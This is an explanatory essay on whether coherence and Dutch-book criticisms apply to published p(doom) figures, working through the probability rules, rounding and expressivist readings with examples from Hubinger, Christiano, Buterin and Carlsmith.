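# Do coherence and Dutch-book criticisms apply to AI risk figures offered to express concern?

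## What it means to call an AI risk figure incoherent

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. People who follow the field call such a number a p(doom), a stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Critics sometimes object that a person's p(doom) does not fit other probabilities the same person has stated, for instance about how soon very capable AI will arrive. That objection draws on about a century of philosophical work on why a rational person's probabilities ought to fit together. But that work concerns degrees of belief, and some people state a percentage for other reasons, such as to sound an alarm.

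Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning getting AI that is far more capable than any person to do what people intend. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he worried about AI using its own abilities to build a smarter version of itself. The number was his own, and Financial Express cautioned readers against treating it as an official Anthropic forecast.

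Speakers differ over what counts as doom. Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Speakers also use different time periods, and often don't state one. Hubinger's figure is unusually well specified because he named the event (all humans dead), the cause and the period.

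### Credences and the rules of probability

A credence is a person's confidence that something is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so 10% confidence is a credence of 0.1. Ordinary beliefs already come in degrees. *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, gives the example of a person who believes that he will eat Italian sausages tonight and that the sun will set tonight, but is much less confident about the sausages.

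The scale is a convention (0 to 100 would do as well), but it is less obvious what the number measures. One promising approach, from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is to tie credences, at least in part, to the choices a person is disposed to make. Somebody with a credence of 0.1 in rain will usually leave the umbrella at home, and somebody with 0.9 will usually take it. The textbook rejects the idea that a credence is the strength of a feeling of conviction, because the rules of probability would then require people to have that feeling at full intensity whenever they think about a logical truth, and it is hard to see why rationality should demand that.

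A set of credences is coherent if it follows the rules of probability and incoherent if it breaks any of them. Those rules rest on Kolmogorov's three axioms. The first is that every credence lies between 0 and 1. The second is that a logical certainty, such as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't", has credence 1. The third is that when two events cannot both happen, such as a single die roll showing a one and showing a two, the credence that one or the other happens equals the sum of their separate credences. A person who gives 0.4 to one such event, 0.2 to the other and 0.5 to "one or the other" has broken this addition rule, because the last figure should be 0.6.

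When people argue about AI, some consequences of the axioms come up more often than the axioms themselves. Credences in an event and in its not happening must add up to 1, so someone who is 0.6 confident that it is raining and 0.6 confident that it is not has a total that is 0.2 too high. Under the inclusion rule, a narrower event cannot have a higher credence than a wider event that contains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* gives the example of someone who is more confident that a die will land on six than that it will land on an even number. This breaks the rule because six is an even number. The rule also applies to periods of time, so rain on Saturday cannot be more probable than rain at some point that weekend.

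The last rule needs the idea of a conditional credence, which is how confident a person is in one thing on the supposition that another is true. The credence that both things happen equals the credence in the second multiplied by the credence in the first given the second. With the die, an even number has probability 1/2, a six given an even number has 1/3, and the product is 1/6, which is the probability of a six. If one adds up such products over every way things might go, the result is an overall figure. Suppose a person gives 0.5 to a cloudy day tomorrow, 0.6 to rain if it is cloudy and 0.1 to rain if it is clear. Then:

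P(rain) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The person's figure for rain must be 0.35. Even someone who has never considered the chance of rain on a clear day is committed to at least 0.3, because the cloudy days alone contribute that much.

Probabilism is the thesis that a rational person's credences are coherent. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, the thesis is not especially controversial by the standards of philosophy, although the arguments for it are. Because it is about credences, it does not by itself cover every percentage a person states.

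### The criticism, and why it needs two figures

Hubinger's two statements, one putting the risk low and the other above 10%, are consistent under the inclusion rule. Extinction caused by present models is a narrower event than extinction caused by any AI that exists in the next ten years, so it should have the lower figure, and it does. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported the two statements together as a single position, in which the concern is about more capable systems that do not exist yet.

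Small changes in wording can make a figure seem incoherent. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* applies the figure to "this decade", but Hubinger wrote "the next decade". Giving the same probability for a shorter period is a stronger claim than the one he made. A critic relying on the summary could therefore find a conflict with his views on timing that isn't in his own words.

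A critic who calls someone's p(doom) incoherent is claiming that it is too high or too low to fit with other probabilities the same person has stated. These may be a timeline (the probability that AI of some level arrives by some date), a conditional probability (how likely catastrophe is if such AI arrives), or both. Suppose someone gives more than 10% to extinction by superintelligence within ten years, but only 5% to superintelligence arriving in that time. Superintelligence cannot kill everyone before it exists, so the first event cannot be more probable than the second, and the figures break the inclusion rule. Or suppose someone gives 50% to superintelligence by 2040, 40% to extinction by 2040 if it does arrive by then, and 5% to extinction by 2040 overall. Multiplying the first two figures gives 20%, and the overall probability must be at least that high because it also includes extinction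 from other causes.

A single figure for human extinction from AI cannot be incoherent on its own, because extinction is neither logically certain nor logically impossible, and the axioms therefore allow any figure from 0 to 1. Even the 99.99% that Scribner attributes to the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy is coherent by itself. A single figure can break the axioms if it is given to a logical certainty or impossibility. Giving 0.9 to "it will rain or it will not" would break the second axiom, for example, but nobody's p(doom) is about an event of that sort. A critic can still argue that a lone figure is foolish or rests on no evidence, but that is a different complaint and needs different support. Incoherence is even harder to show for Hubinger's figure, ">10%", because it is only a lower bound. Any probability above 0.1 satisfies it, so a critic would need other figures of his that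 together limit the probability to 0.1 or less.

Two people who disagree are not incoherent either. Figures can be incoherent only if one person holds them at the same time and they are about events that the rules connect. That last requirement is easy to miss with real statements. For example, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports two figures from Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He sees a one in three chance, without any slowdown, of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, and a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

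The rules of probability do not allow us to multiply these figures and conclude that Christiano's risk of disaster within the year is one in six. The 50% is conditional on a policy of building AI as fast and as easily as possible. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) gives the same condition and adds that Christiano hopes people will do better than that. The 50% also has no deadline. The multiplication would need his credence in a disaster within the year, given that superintelligence arrives within the year, which is a different number.

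Critics of p(doom) also use "incoherent" in a looser way. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls the concept of misalignment incoherent because people call AI models misaligned both when the models follow instructions (to make a bioweapon, say) and when they don't. This complaint about a muddled concept could be correct even if every p(doom) figure obeyed the rules of probability, and someone with a clear concept of misalignment could still give figures that break those rules.

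### Why credences should be coherent

Two main arguments for probabilism bear on AI risk figures. One is the Dutch-book argument, which says that a person who buys and sells bets at prices matching incoherent credences will accept some set of bets, called a Dutch book, that together lose money whatever happens. Its defenders take this guaranteed loss as a sign that something is wrong with the credences themselves. Frank Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing in "Truth and Probability", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant to show.

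The accuracy argument is about how far credences are from the truth, not about money. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whichever propositions turn out to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, James Joyce proved a result of this kind in 1998 for every measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions.

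### Two meanings of "expressive"

A speaker accused of incoherence may reply that the figure was "expressive" and not a forecast, but the technical sense of "expressive" does not help the speaker.

According to credal expressivism, a person who says "it will probably rain" is voicing a credence rather than describing the weather or their own mind, somewhat as a person who says "ouch" voices pain without describing it. A credal expressivist would say that Hubinger voiced a credence above 0.1 in extinction within ten years. That is still a credence, and if probabilism is true, it should cohere with his others. Whether the criticism applies therefore doesn't depend on whether credal expressivists are right about what the sentence means.

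The other use of the word is the everyday one, in which a person expresses concern. Suppose a parent shouts up a tree that her child has a ninety percent chance of breaking an arm, then goes back to her book. She is worried and wants the child to come down, but she does not have a credence of 0.9 in a broken arm. If she did, she would be climbing the tree. Her number is an expressively offered figure, one that a speaker gives to voice concern, make a point or show allegiance rather than to report a credence. If the child objected that her figure did not fit her willingness to let him climb the same tree yesterday, he would be misunderstanding her.

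Some AI risk figures may be like the parent's. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people outside the laboratories increasingly hear them as a safety alarm, while inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This is stronger evidence of how listeners interpret the numbers than of what any particular speaker meant. A number can also be rough without being expressive in this sense. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". He was saying that the figures have little basis, but a gut feeling about whether something will happen can still be a credence.

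Hubinger's words suggest that he was reporting a credence, though they leave some room for doubt. He uses "earnestly believe" for the claim that AI *could* kill all humans, which involves no number, and gives the figure in the next sentence with "I personally think". He may well have been both expressing concern and reporting a credence, as people often do, and in that case the critic has a credence to examine. The difficult case is someone who expresses concern with a number but has no credence of that size.

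Suppose a speaker gives a p(doom) to express concern, and it does not fit the speaker's timelines. A critic who calls the speaker incoherent may be mistaken, because coherence rules apply to credences and the figure was never one. But the speaker chose a percentage when an exclamation mark could have expressed concern (Hubinger used both), and listeners who take the figure at face value will compare it with other figures and perhaps plan around it. One could hold that anyone who uses the language of probability must follow its rules, so the criticism does apply. A third possibility is that the speaker did something wrong, but the fault was letting people mistake an expression of alarm for an estimate, not incoherence. Choosing between these answers depends on what the Dutch-book and accuracy arguments assume about the figures they apply to, and on whether anyone other than the speaker can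 tell if the figure was a credence or an expression of concern.

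## Testing a set of stated figures for incoherence

A hypothetical speaker gives three probabilities in one interview. She gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2035 and, if it does, a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. A few minutes later, she puts her overall p(doom) by 2050 at 10%. Each figure sounds moderate and breaks no rule of probability by itself, but the three are incoherent together because the first two imply an overall risk of at least 20%.

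Let A stand for the arrival of human-level AI by 2035 and D for an AI catastrophe by 2050. P(D) is her credence in the catastrophe. P(D | A), read as "the probability of D given A", is her credence in the catastrophe supposing that human-level AI arrives by 2035.

### Four tests

The inclusion rule supplies the first test. If every way for a narrow event N to happen is also a way for a wide event W to happen, then:

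P(N) ≤ P(W)

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asks his guests for a p(doom), and some give more than one. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Justin Helps, a science educator, told Shapira that his was 70% by 2100 and 5% by 2040. A catastrophe by 2040 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so coherence requires that the 2040 figure be no higher than the 2100 figure, and Helps's figures meet that requirement.

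The second test is that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1:

P(D) + P(not D) = 1

People seldom state both the probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't, and when they seem to, the two outcomes are often not exact opposites. For example, someone might give 20% to human extinction and 50% to AI turning out well. These figures need not add up to 100%, as those for extinction and no extinction must, because the other 30% may belong to bad futures in which people survive, for instance under AI systems that have taken control.

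The third test compares an overall figure with a timeline and a conditional probability:

P(D) ≥ P(A) × P(D | A)

This is where the hypothetical speaker fails. Her first two figures give 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so her overall figure should be at least 20%, and she said 10%. (A clever bettor could offer her bets, each fair by her own figures, that would lose her money whatever happened.) The size of the problem is easier to see if we also include the futures in which human-level AI does not arrive by 2035:

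0.10 = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × P(D | not A)

The only solution is P(D | not A) = −0.2, a credence of minus 20% in catastrophe without early AI, and credences cannot be negative. For that credence to be between 0% and 100%, her overall figure must be between 20% and 70%.

The test doesn't show which of the three figures is wrong. She could raise the overall figure to 20%, lower the conditional figure from 40% to 20%, or lower her timeline figure from 50% to 25%. Each change is just large enough, and only if she assumes there is no risk when human-level AI doesn't arrive by 2035. AI that arrived in 2036 would still have fourteen years to cause a catastrophe by 2050. If she gives catastrophe a 10% chance in that case and keeps her first two figures, her overall figure comes to 25%. A critic who tells her that her p(doom) is "really" 20% has chosen one of these changes for her, when on reflection she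 might prefer to revise her timeline.

The fourth test concerns change over time. Today's credence should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of the credences one might have tomorrow, each weighted by how likely one thinks it is:

P(D) today = sum of [chance of each possible tomorrow × P(D) in that tomorrow]

Suppose a person will check a weather forecast this evening. She thinks it is equally likely to predict rain, which would raise her credence in rain to 50%, or clear skies, which would lower it to 10%. Her credence now should be the average, 30%. If it is 15%, she expects the forecast to raise it on average, and she could correct it now.

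For the hypothetical speaker, the fourth test gives the same answer as the third if she expects that, once human-level AI arrives, she will give catastrophe the 40% probability she now gives it on the supposition that such AI arrives. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she will come to hold that 40% credence, so her credence in catastrophe today should be at least 20%. The first three tests follow directly from the rules of probability for credences held at one time. The fourth also assumes that the person will respond to evidence in the way she now thinks right.

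### Different events under one word

The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, when a critic compares figures for different things. The word "doom" makes this likely because it can refer to different outcomes. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Things can go really badly without everyone dying, so these figures don't show whether Amodei is more pessimistic than Hinton about extinction. If one person held both views, the pair would pass the first test, since extinction is the narrower event and has the lower figure.

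Another of Shapira's guests, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan, presents a harder case. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he told Shapira that there was a 5% chance of every human body being discarded for a silicon substrate by 2050, but put p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". The date is the same, so the figures' coherence depends on whether discarding every human body counts as doom. If it does, the figures are incoherent, because an event can't be more probable than a wider event that includes it. If people who move to silicon are still living people, the 5% lies outside doom and the figures are consistent. Narayanan also says in the interview that all biological creatures might die, while ruling out the death of all humans, and he can hold both only on the second reading. Someone who finds that reading strange is objecting to what he counts as a human being, not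 to the coherence of his figures.

Under the fourth test, his 0% also requires him to be certain that no evidence, however alarming, will ever raise the figure. Credences are never negative, so his possible future credences can average zero only if all of them are zero. A figure of 0.1% would not require this certainty.

### Periods and conditions that get lost

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" and a few sentences later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. This shortens the period from ten years to about four, much as the summary in the Los Angeles Times did. Such a change could make coherent figures look incoherent. If Hubinger had also given an 8% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and thought that only superintelligence could kill everyone, his own figure would be consistent with those beliefs,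 because superintelligence might arrive in 2033 and kill everyone then. The restated figure would be inconsistent with them, because it would make extinction by 2030 more probable than superintelligence by 2030.

Helps's two figures are easier to examine because both periods are explicit. Shapira asks separately whether AI will be able to kill everyone and whether, if able, it will. Helps puts the second at about 95%. If that applies to both of his dates, his 70% by 2100 implies a chance of about 74% that AI has the ability by then (0.70 ÷ 0.95), and his 5% by 2040 implies a chance of about 5%. He must therefore think AI is very unlikely to have this ability by 2040, and he does tell Shapira that current systems seem a long way from it. Many people expect it sooner, and they may be right, but Helps's figures are consistent with each other.

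Conditions are the easiest thing to lose. After Paul Christiano published a list of his probabilities in 2023, a reader with a much higher estimate discussed it with him. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%. If nobody made any effort to prevent it, he said, the chance would be more like 50%, and if the lack of effort continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, perhaps 80% or 90%. Quoted without their conditions, these are three answers to one question from one person. With the conditions restored they are compatible, and the third test even yields something new from the first two:

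0.15 ≥ P(no effort) × 0.5

So Christiano should put the chance of no effort at 30% at most. He added that it wasn't clear what "no effort" covers, since developers would presumably take some precautions just to make a good product. The reader's figure, above 95%, had a different condition, that whatever measures people try turn out to be insufficient. That condition already includes much of the failure, which helps to explain why the figure is so high. Treating the 95% and the 50% as answers to the same question would exaggerate the disagreement, though Christiano thought a real disagreement remained.

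### Buterin's two figures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave two figures on Doom Debates that look as if they might conflict. A listener who wrote about the interview reported them as about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. If the extinction he had in mind is extinction by AI, every such extinction is a case of doom, and dividing one figure by the other gives a conditional probability:

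P(extinction by 2050 | doom) = 0.09 ÷ 0.12 = 0.75

Since 9% is a minimum, the conditional probability is at least 75%. The listener thought that was much too high. It leaves at most 3 percentage points for all other forms of doom combined, including extinction after 2050 and AI taking control but letting people live.

Buterin's figures are coherent, because his narrower event has the lower figure and the rules allow a conditional probability of 75%. The listener objects that this conditional is implausible, an objection that rests on views about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The listener's own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, which imply 17%. In his 2023 list, the other comparison, Christiano gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI and 46% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in the same period. Extinction would be a special case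 of both, so his figures imply at most 43% (20 ÷ 46) for extinction given a ruined future. The comparison with Buterin is loose, because Christiano's ten years end in 2050 only if powerful AI arrives in 2040.

The listener suspected that Buterin would raise his figure for doom if he thought it over, and leave his extinction figure roughly unchanged. Buterin might do that, but he could also lower the extinction figure or defend the 75%.

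All of this assumes that "extinction by 2050" meant extinction by AI. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by defining the term, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he uses "x-risk" to mean extinction from AI and not extinction in general. If Buterin's 9% included, say, 3 points for nuclear war and pandemics without AI involvement, only 6 points would count as part of doom and the conditional would drop to 50%. If he meant extinction from any cause and didn't specify the shares, the two figures would put no limit on the conditional.

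### Christiano's list

Christiano wrote his list after people misinterpreted some numbers he gave on a podcast. He wanted to distinguish dying from having a bad future, and an AI takeover from other disasters that building AI might cause. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half.

| Event | Probability | Time limit he stated |
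|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | none |
| Those systems do not, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% | "further down the line" |
| Any AI takeover | 22% | none |
| Most humans die | 20% | within ten years of powerful AI |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% | none, but part of the 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% | within ten years of powerful AI |

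Anyone looking for "Christiano's p(doom)" could take 20%, 22% or 46% from this list. These figures are for different events, and they are consistent where the rules of probability connect them. The two routes to a takeover exclude each other, so their probabilities of 15% and 7% should add up to the 22% for takeover, and they do. Death by takeover is a narrower event than either takeover or death, and its 11% is lower than the figure for each.

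Dividing 11% by 22% doesn't show that Christiano thinks half of all takeovers would kill most people, because the two figures may cover different periods. The 11% is part of the 20%, so it covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no stated time limit. A reader noticed this after drawing a diagram of the list. If there were another 3% for takeovers that kill most people later than that, the share would be 14 ÷ 22, or about 64%.

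If Christiano had said in another interview that a takeover would kill most people 60% of the time, a critic could multiply 22% by 60%, get 13%, and claim that the 11% in his list violates the third test. But the 11% covers only deaths within ten years, so the extra 2 points could be later deaths, and the figures would not conflict. When a reader asked whether "further down the line" still meant within ten years, Christiano replied that he thought almost all the probability of takeover fell in that period. He said he hadn't drawn the distinction in the list and that his views weren't precise enough to draw it.

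### How much rounding excuses

Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having considered new evidence. He recommended against deferring to any of the numbers, and said that only the 15% was even related to his day job.

Rough figures can fail a coherence test even when the credences behind them would pass. A fair tester therefore replaces each figure with the range of credences the speaker might have rounded to it, and checks whether any combination within those ranges passes. For the hypothetical speaker, this means comparing the smallest product her first two figures allow with the largest overall credence her 10% allows.

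If she rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, her 50% stands for anything between 45% and 55%. One way to interpret rounding to half a significant figure is as a scale that runs 1%, 3%, 10%, 30%, where each step multiplies by about 3.2 (the square root of ten). A figure then stands for anything within a factor of about 1.8, so 10% covers 5.6% to 17.8%. For figures close to 100%, the factor has to apply to the chance that the event does *not* happen, since otherwise the range would go above 100%.

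| How coarsely she rounds | Smallest product | Largest overall figure | Excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the nearest point | 49.5% × 39.5% = 19.6% | 10.5% | No |
| To the nearest five points | 47.5% × 37.5% = 17.8% | 12.5% | No |
| To the nearest ten points | 45% × 35% = 15.8% | 15% | No |
| To half a significant figure | 28% × 22.5% = 6.3% | 17.8% | Yes |

Rounding to the nearest ten percent therefore doesn't account for her inconsistency, though it comes within a percentage point of doing so. Treating her figures as precise to only half a significant figure easily accounts for it. Her product is twice her overall figure, so if the error is spread evenly over the three numbers, each has to be off by a factor of only 1.26 (the cube root of two). Credences of about 40%, 32% and 13% would be coherent. At this level of precision, three figures can be out of line by a factor of up to 5.6, and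 two figures under the inclusion rule by a factor of up to 3.2, before the tester has grounds to call them incoherent.

However, all three of her errors have to lean the right way. If her 50% and 40% were exact, the 10% would have to stand for 20%, which is more than rounding to half a significant figure allows. If she claims that much roughness, she has also told her listeners only that her p(doom) is between about 6% and 18%, and she can hardly object when one of them quotes it as 6%.

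Not every speaker can defend a figure as a rough estimate. Shapira interviewed Liam Robins, who had published a post titled "My P(doom) is 3.38%". Two decimal places justify a strict test, since they suggest that Robins could tell 3.38% from 3.4%. By the end of the conversation he had moved from 3% to 8%, so his view was less settled than the decimals suggested. Speakers who give round numbers vary too, and survey answers even shift with the wording of the question, but listeners can at least expect that variation when they hear a round number.

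### Expecting to be more worried later

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. A company releases an impressive new AI model, and people who had expected AI to improve at about that speed become more worried anyway. The extra worry would make sense if the model had surprised them. But by the fourth test, someone who expects the improvement, and expects it to leave her more worried, should be more worried now.

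His main example uses GPT-6, which was still years away when he wrote. A person gives 80% to GPT-6 being "scary smart". If it is, her p(doom) will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her p(doom) today should then be:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

While a scary model is still an abstraction to her, though, she may guess that seeing one would bring her estimate only to 20%. The same calculation then gives 18%. When the model arrives, she finds herself at 50%, so 18% was too low, given what she already expected GPT-6 to be like. Carlsmith compares her to a young man who signs up for a war and would agree that the trenches will be horrible, but does not yet feel it.

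Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the probability of sufficiently advanced AI systems by 2070 at 65% and the probability of doom by the same date at 5%. Dividing the second by the first gives about 8%, so he was predicting that he would be about 92% confident of survival once such systems existed. Like Buterin's 75%, the 8% broke no rule of probability. But Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that by machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of doom.

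You can be coherent and still predict which way your credence will probably move. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. A mile on, you will either see a sign that says there is no waterfall, or see no sign and know that there is one. You are therefore 80% sure that your credence in dying is about to rise to 10%. This is coherent because there is a 20% chance that it will fall to zero instead, and the probability-weighted average is still 8%.

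A predictable rise is fine, then, as long as it is small enough for the possible falls to balance it. The chance that a credence will grow to *x* times its present size can be at most 1/*x*. If you are at 1% now, you can give at most a 10% chance to being at 10% later, because a higher chance would put the average of your possible later credences above 1%. The hypothetical speaker breaks this limit. She gives a 50% chance to an event that would raise her credence from 10% to 40%, but she can give a fourfold rise at most a 25% chance. The limit also applies to people who are very worried. Someone at 99.99%, Yampolskiy's reported figure, can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%, because the probability they give to the opposite outcome would have to rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

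The fourth test does not apply to someone who is prepared to say in advance that her future alarm will be unreasonable. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once she is on the plane. She should not raise it beforehand, because she thinks the later estimate will be a mistake. A sceptic about AI risk could say the same of the fright that a good demonstration would give her. Carlsmith calls the sceptic's case a judgement call and mostly sides with her later self, who will have seen much more of the evidence.

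Feelings that go up and down are harder to handle. Carlsmith writes that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he can hardly remember the argument for doom. Large swings are compatible with the fourth test if they are unpredictable and average out, but regular swings are not. A reader of his essay considered someone who expects to go from 20% to 30% and back, ten times over. By the limit above, each rise has a chance of at most 2/3 (20 ÷ 30). Each fall has a chance of at most 7/8, because the credence in *no* doom would go from 70% to 80%. Ten full cycles therefore have a chance of at most (2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰, or about half a percent, yet a person who knows her own moods may be quite sure that the cycles will continue.

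Carlsmith is wary of concluding that people whose figures change with their mood are incoherent. He again passes on a suggestion from Grace: people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so the number they give depends on which part they are considering. On that account, a change of mood leads people to read roughly the same evidence differently. A reader of Christiano's list similarly proposed that someone whose answers run from 33% to 66% should report the average, about 50%, or the range. The test should then use the average and include the daily variation in the allowance for rounding.

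A changed figure is weak evidence of incoherence. When Robins was at 3%, the limit allowed him up to a 37.5% chance (3 ÷ 8) of later being at 8%, so his move was not very surprising. Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. He says that he may simply have been wrong about his own 5%, and that it is best to admit it.

### A procedure

A tester who wants to know whether a person's stated figures are incoherent can go through five steps.

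1. **Same event.** Write out what each figure is about: extinction, takeover, collapse, or something going "really badly", and whether AI has to be the cause.
2. **Same period.** Put an end date on each figure, in the speaker's own words and not a reporter's. If the speaker gave none, allow for any date that she might have meant.
3. **Same conditions.** Note whether a figure supposes that people make no effort, make the usual effort, or try and fail. Use a conditional figure only as P(D | A), never as P(D).
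4. **Rounding.** Replace each figure by the range that the speaker's own rounding allows, and use the same rule for all of them.
5. **Test.** Look for one number in each range such that together they pass the four tests, leaving out the fourth if the speaker does not trust her later self. If there is such a choice, the charge of incoherence fails. If there is none, at least one of the figures has to change, and the speaker gets to decide which.

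## What a speaker may be doing in giving a figure

Someone who says that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone may be stating how confident she is, and the coherence tests treat her that way. But she could use the same sentence to share only one part of her reasoning, to give the risk if governments do nothing, or mainly to get them to act.

### Reporting a credence and voicing one

Liam Robins titled a post "My P(doom) is 3.38%", which is literally a statement about Robins. He was reporting a credence, and he could have been wrong about it, as people sometimes are about their own minds. "There is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone" doesn't mention the speaker. It is less clear what this sentence describes, since AI will either kill everyone or not, and a 3% chance is not a third outcome.

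Descriptivists think that such sentences describe somebody's information. As Beddor explains in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, they take "it might be raining" to mean that rain is consistent with what certain people know. Credal expressivists disagree and think the speaker is only voicing a credence. Beddor traces this idea back to Frank Ramsey and lists Seth Yalcin, Daniel Rothschild and Sarah Moss among those who have developed it more recently.

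Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, uses an example from Allan Gibbard to distinguish expressing a credence from reporting one. Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet outnumbers the enemy's. She expresses a belief, but she is talking about ships, not about her beliefs. If she says that it *probably* does, she likewise expresses confidence while still talking about ships.

Beddor summarises two arguments for this view. One concerns a dog, Fido, who believes that his owner might give him a bone. It is more plausible that Fido gives some credence to getting a bone than that he has beliefs about what his information rules out. The other concerns disagreement. If you say that it might be raining and I disagree, I am not denying that your information leaves rain open. Similarly, a critic who tells Evan Hubinger that the risk is nowhere near 10% isn't denying that he is more than 10% confident, but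 may think that he shouldn't be.

Yalcin makes the idea precise with probability spaces, each of which assigns probabilities to a range of possibilities, following the rules of probability. A sentence corresponds to the set of spaces that fit it. For "probably", these are the spaces that give the event a probability above one half, and for Hubinger's ">10%", those that give extinction within the decade a probability above 0.1. The speaker expresses credences that lie somewhere in that set. The figures of the hypothetical speaker who gave 50%, 40% and 10% correspond to three sets, and no space belongs to all of them. An expressivist can therefore say what is wrong with her figures without treating any of them as a description. But Yalcin treats the spaces as *idealised* representations of what people believe, so his model assumes coherence without justifying it.

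Expressivists have trouble explaining figures inside longer sentences. Someone who says "if there is a 10% chance of extinction, the companies should stop" has not expressed a credence of 0.1 in anything, so expressivists need another account of what "a 10% chance" contributes to the sentence. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Rothschild (2012), in *Expressing Credences*, argues that the problem affects any reasonable account of how we attribute graded judgements to people, not only the expressivist's. He suggests that a good model of imprecise credences, which no single number can capture, would solve it.

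In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz defends the rival view that a credence is itself a thought about how probable the evidence makes something. The main objection is that you might know that your evidence strongly supports either a claim or its negation, without knowing which. It then seems possible to have a credence near 0.5 while being sure that the evidential probability is far from 0.5. A layperson who believed that the technical literature settles whether AI will be safe, but couldn't tell which way, would be in this position. Buchanan and Dogramaci published a new version of the view in 2026, which Schwarz discusses in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*

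Like credal expressivism, the rival view gives a speaker no way to say 3% sincerely without having a credence of about 0.03.

### Loose speech

In loose speech, people say something close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. For example, a person might tell a stranger at 2:57 that it is three o'clock. If the stranger checks his phone and says "2:57, actually", she will agree without feeling that she has taken anything back.

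Probabilities can also be stated loosely. A researcher who says "fifty-fifty" on a stage, but would settle on 40% after an hour's thought, is making a rough claim about her credence. Paul Christiano openly admits to this kind of roughness when he warns that his numbers have half a significant figure. How rough a figure can acceptably be depends on what listeners want it for. If they are wondering whether to worry at all, 50% is close enough to 40%. A critic who wants to multiply it by two other figures needs to know how loosely she was speaking.

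Moss connects credal expressivism with loose speech. People often say flatly that something is so when they are only nearly certain, and she treats this as loose speech. Someone who says "AI is going to kill us all" may therefore have a credence of 0.9 or 0.95, and listeners who took the sentence to express a credence of 1 would be reading too much into it.

### A partial view for others to average

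Sometimes a speaker wants a figure to be useful in an average, and that figure can differ from the speaker's best estimate. A writer who thinks the danger from AI is grave, but hates talk of p(doom), explains this with a jar of beans in a post on the web forum LessWrong. If many people guess how many beans the jar holds, and their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose the first person writes 1,000. The next, an expert, was about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and cautiously writes 3,000. That may well be the expert's best estimate. But because it also reflects the first person's opinion, that opinion counts twice, and the average of the two guesses is 2,000 instead of 3,000.

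The writer distinguishes an inside view, which comes from a person's own reasoning about how AI will go, from an all-things-considered view, which also accounts for other people's opinions and the person's own ignorance. The writer has tried and failed to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well and that doesn't assume some mysterious breakthrough. "In that sense, my P(doom) is 100%," the writer concludes, adding that others should use this number when they calculate an average.

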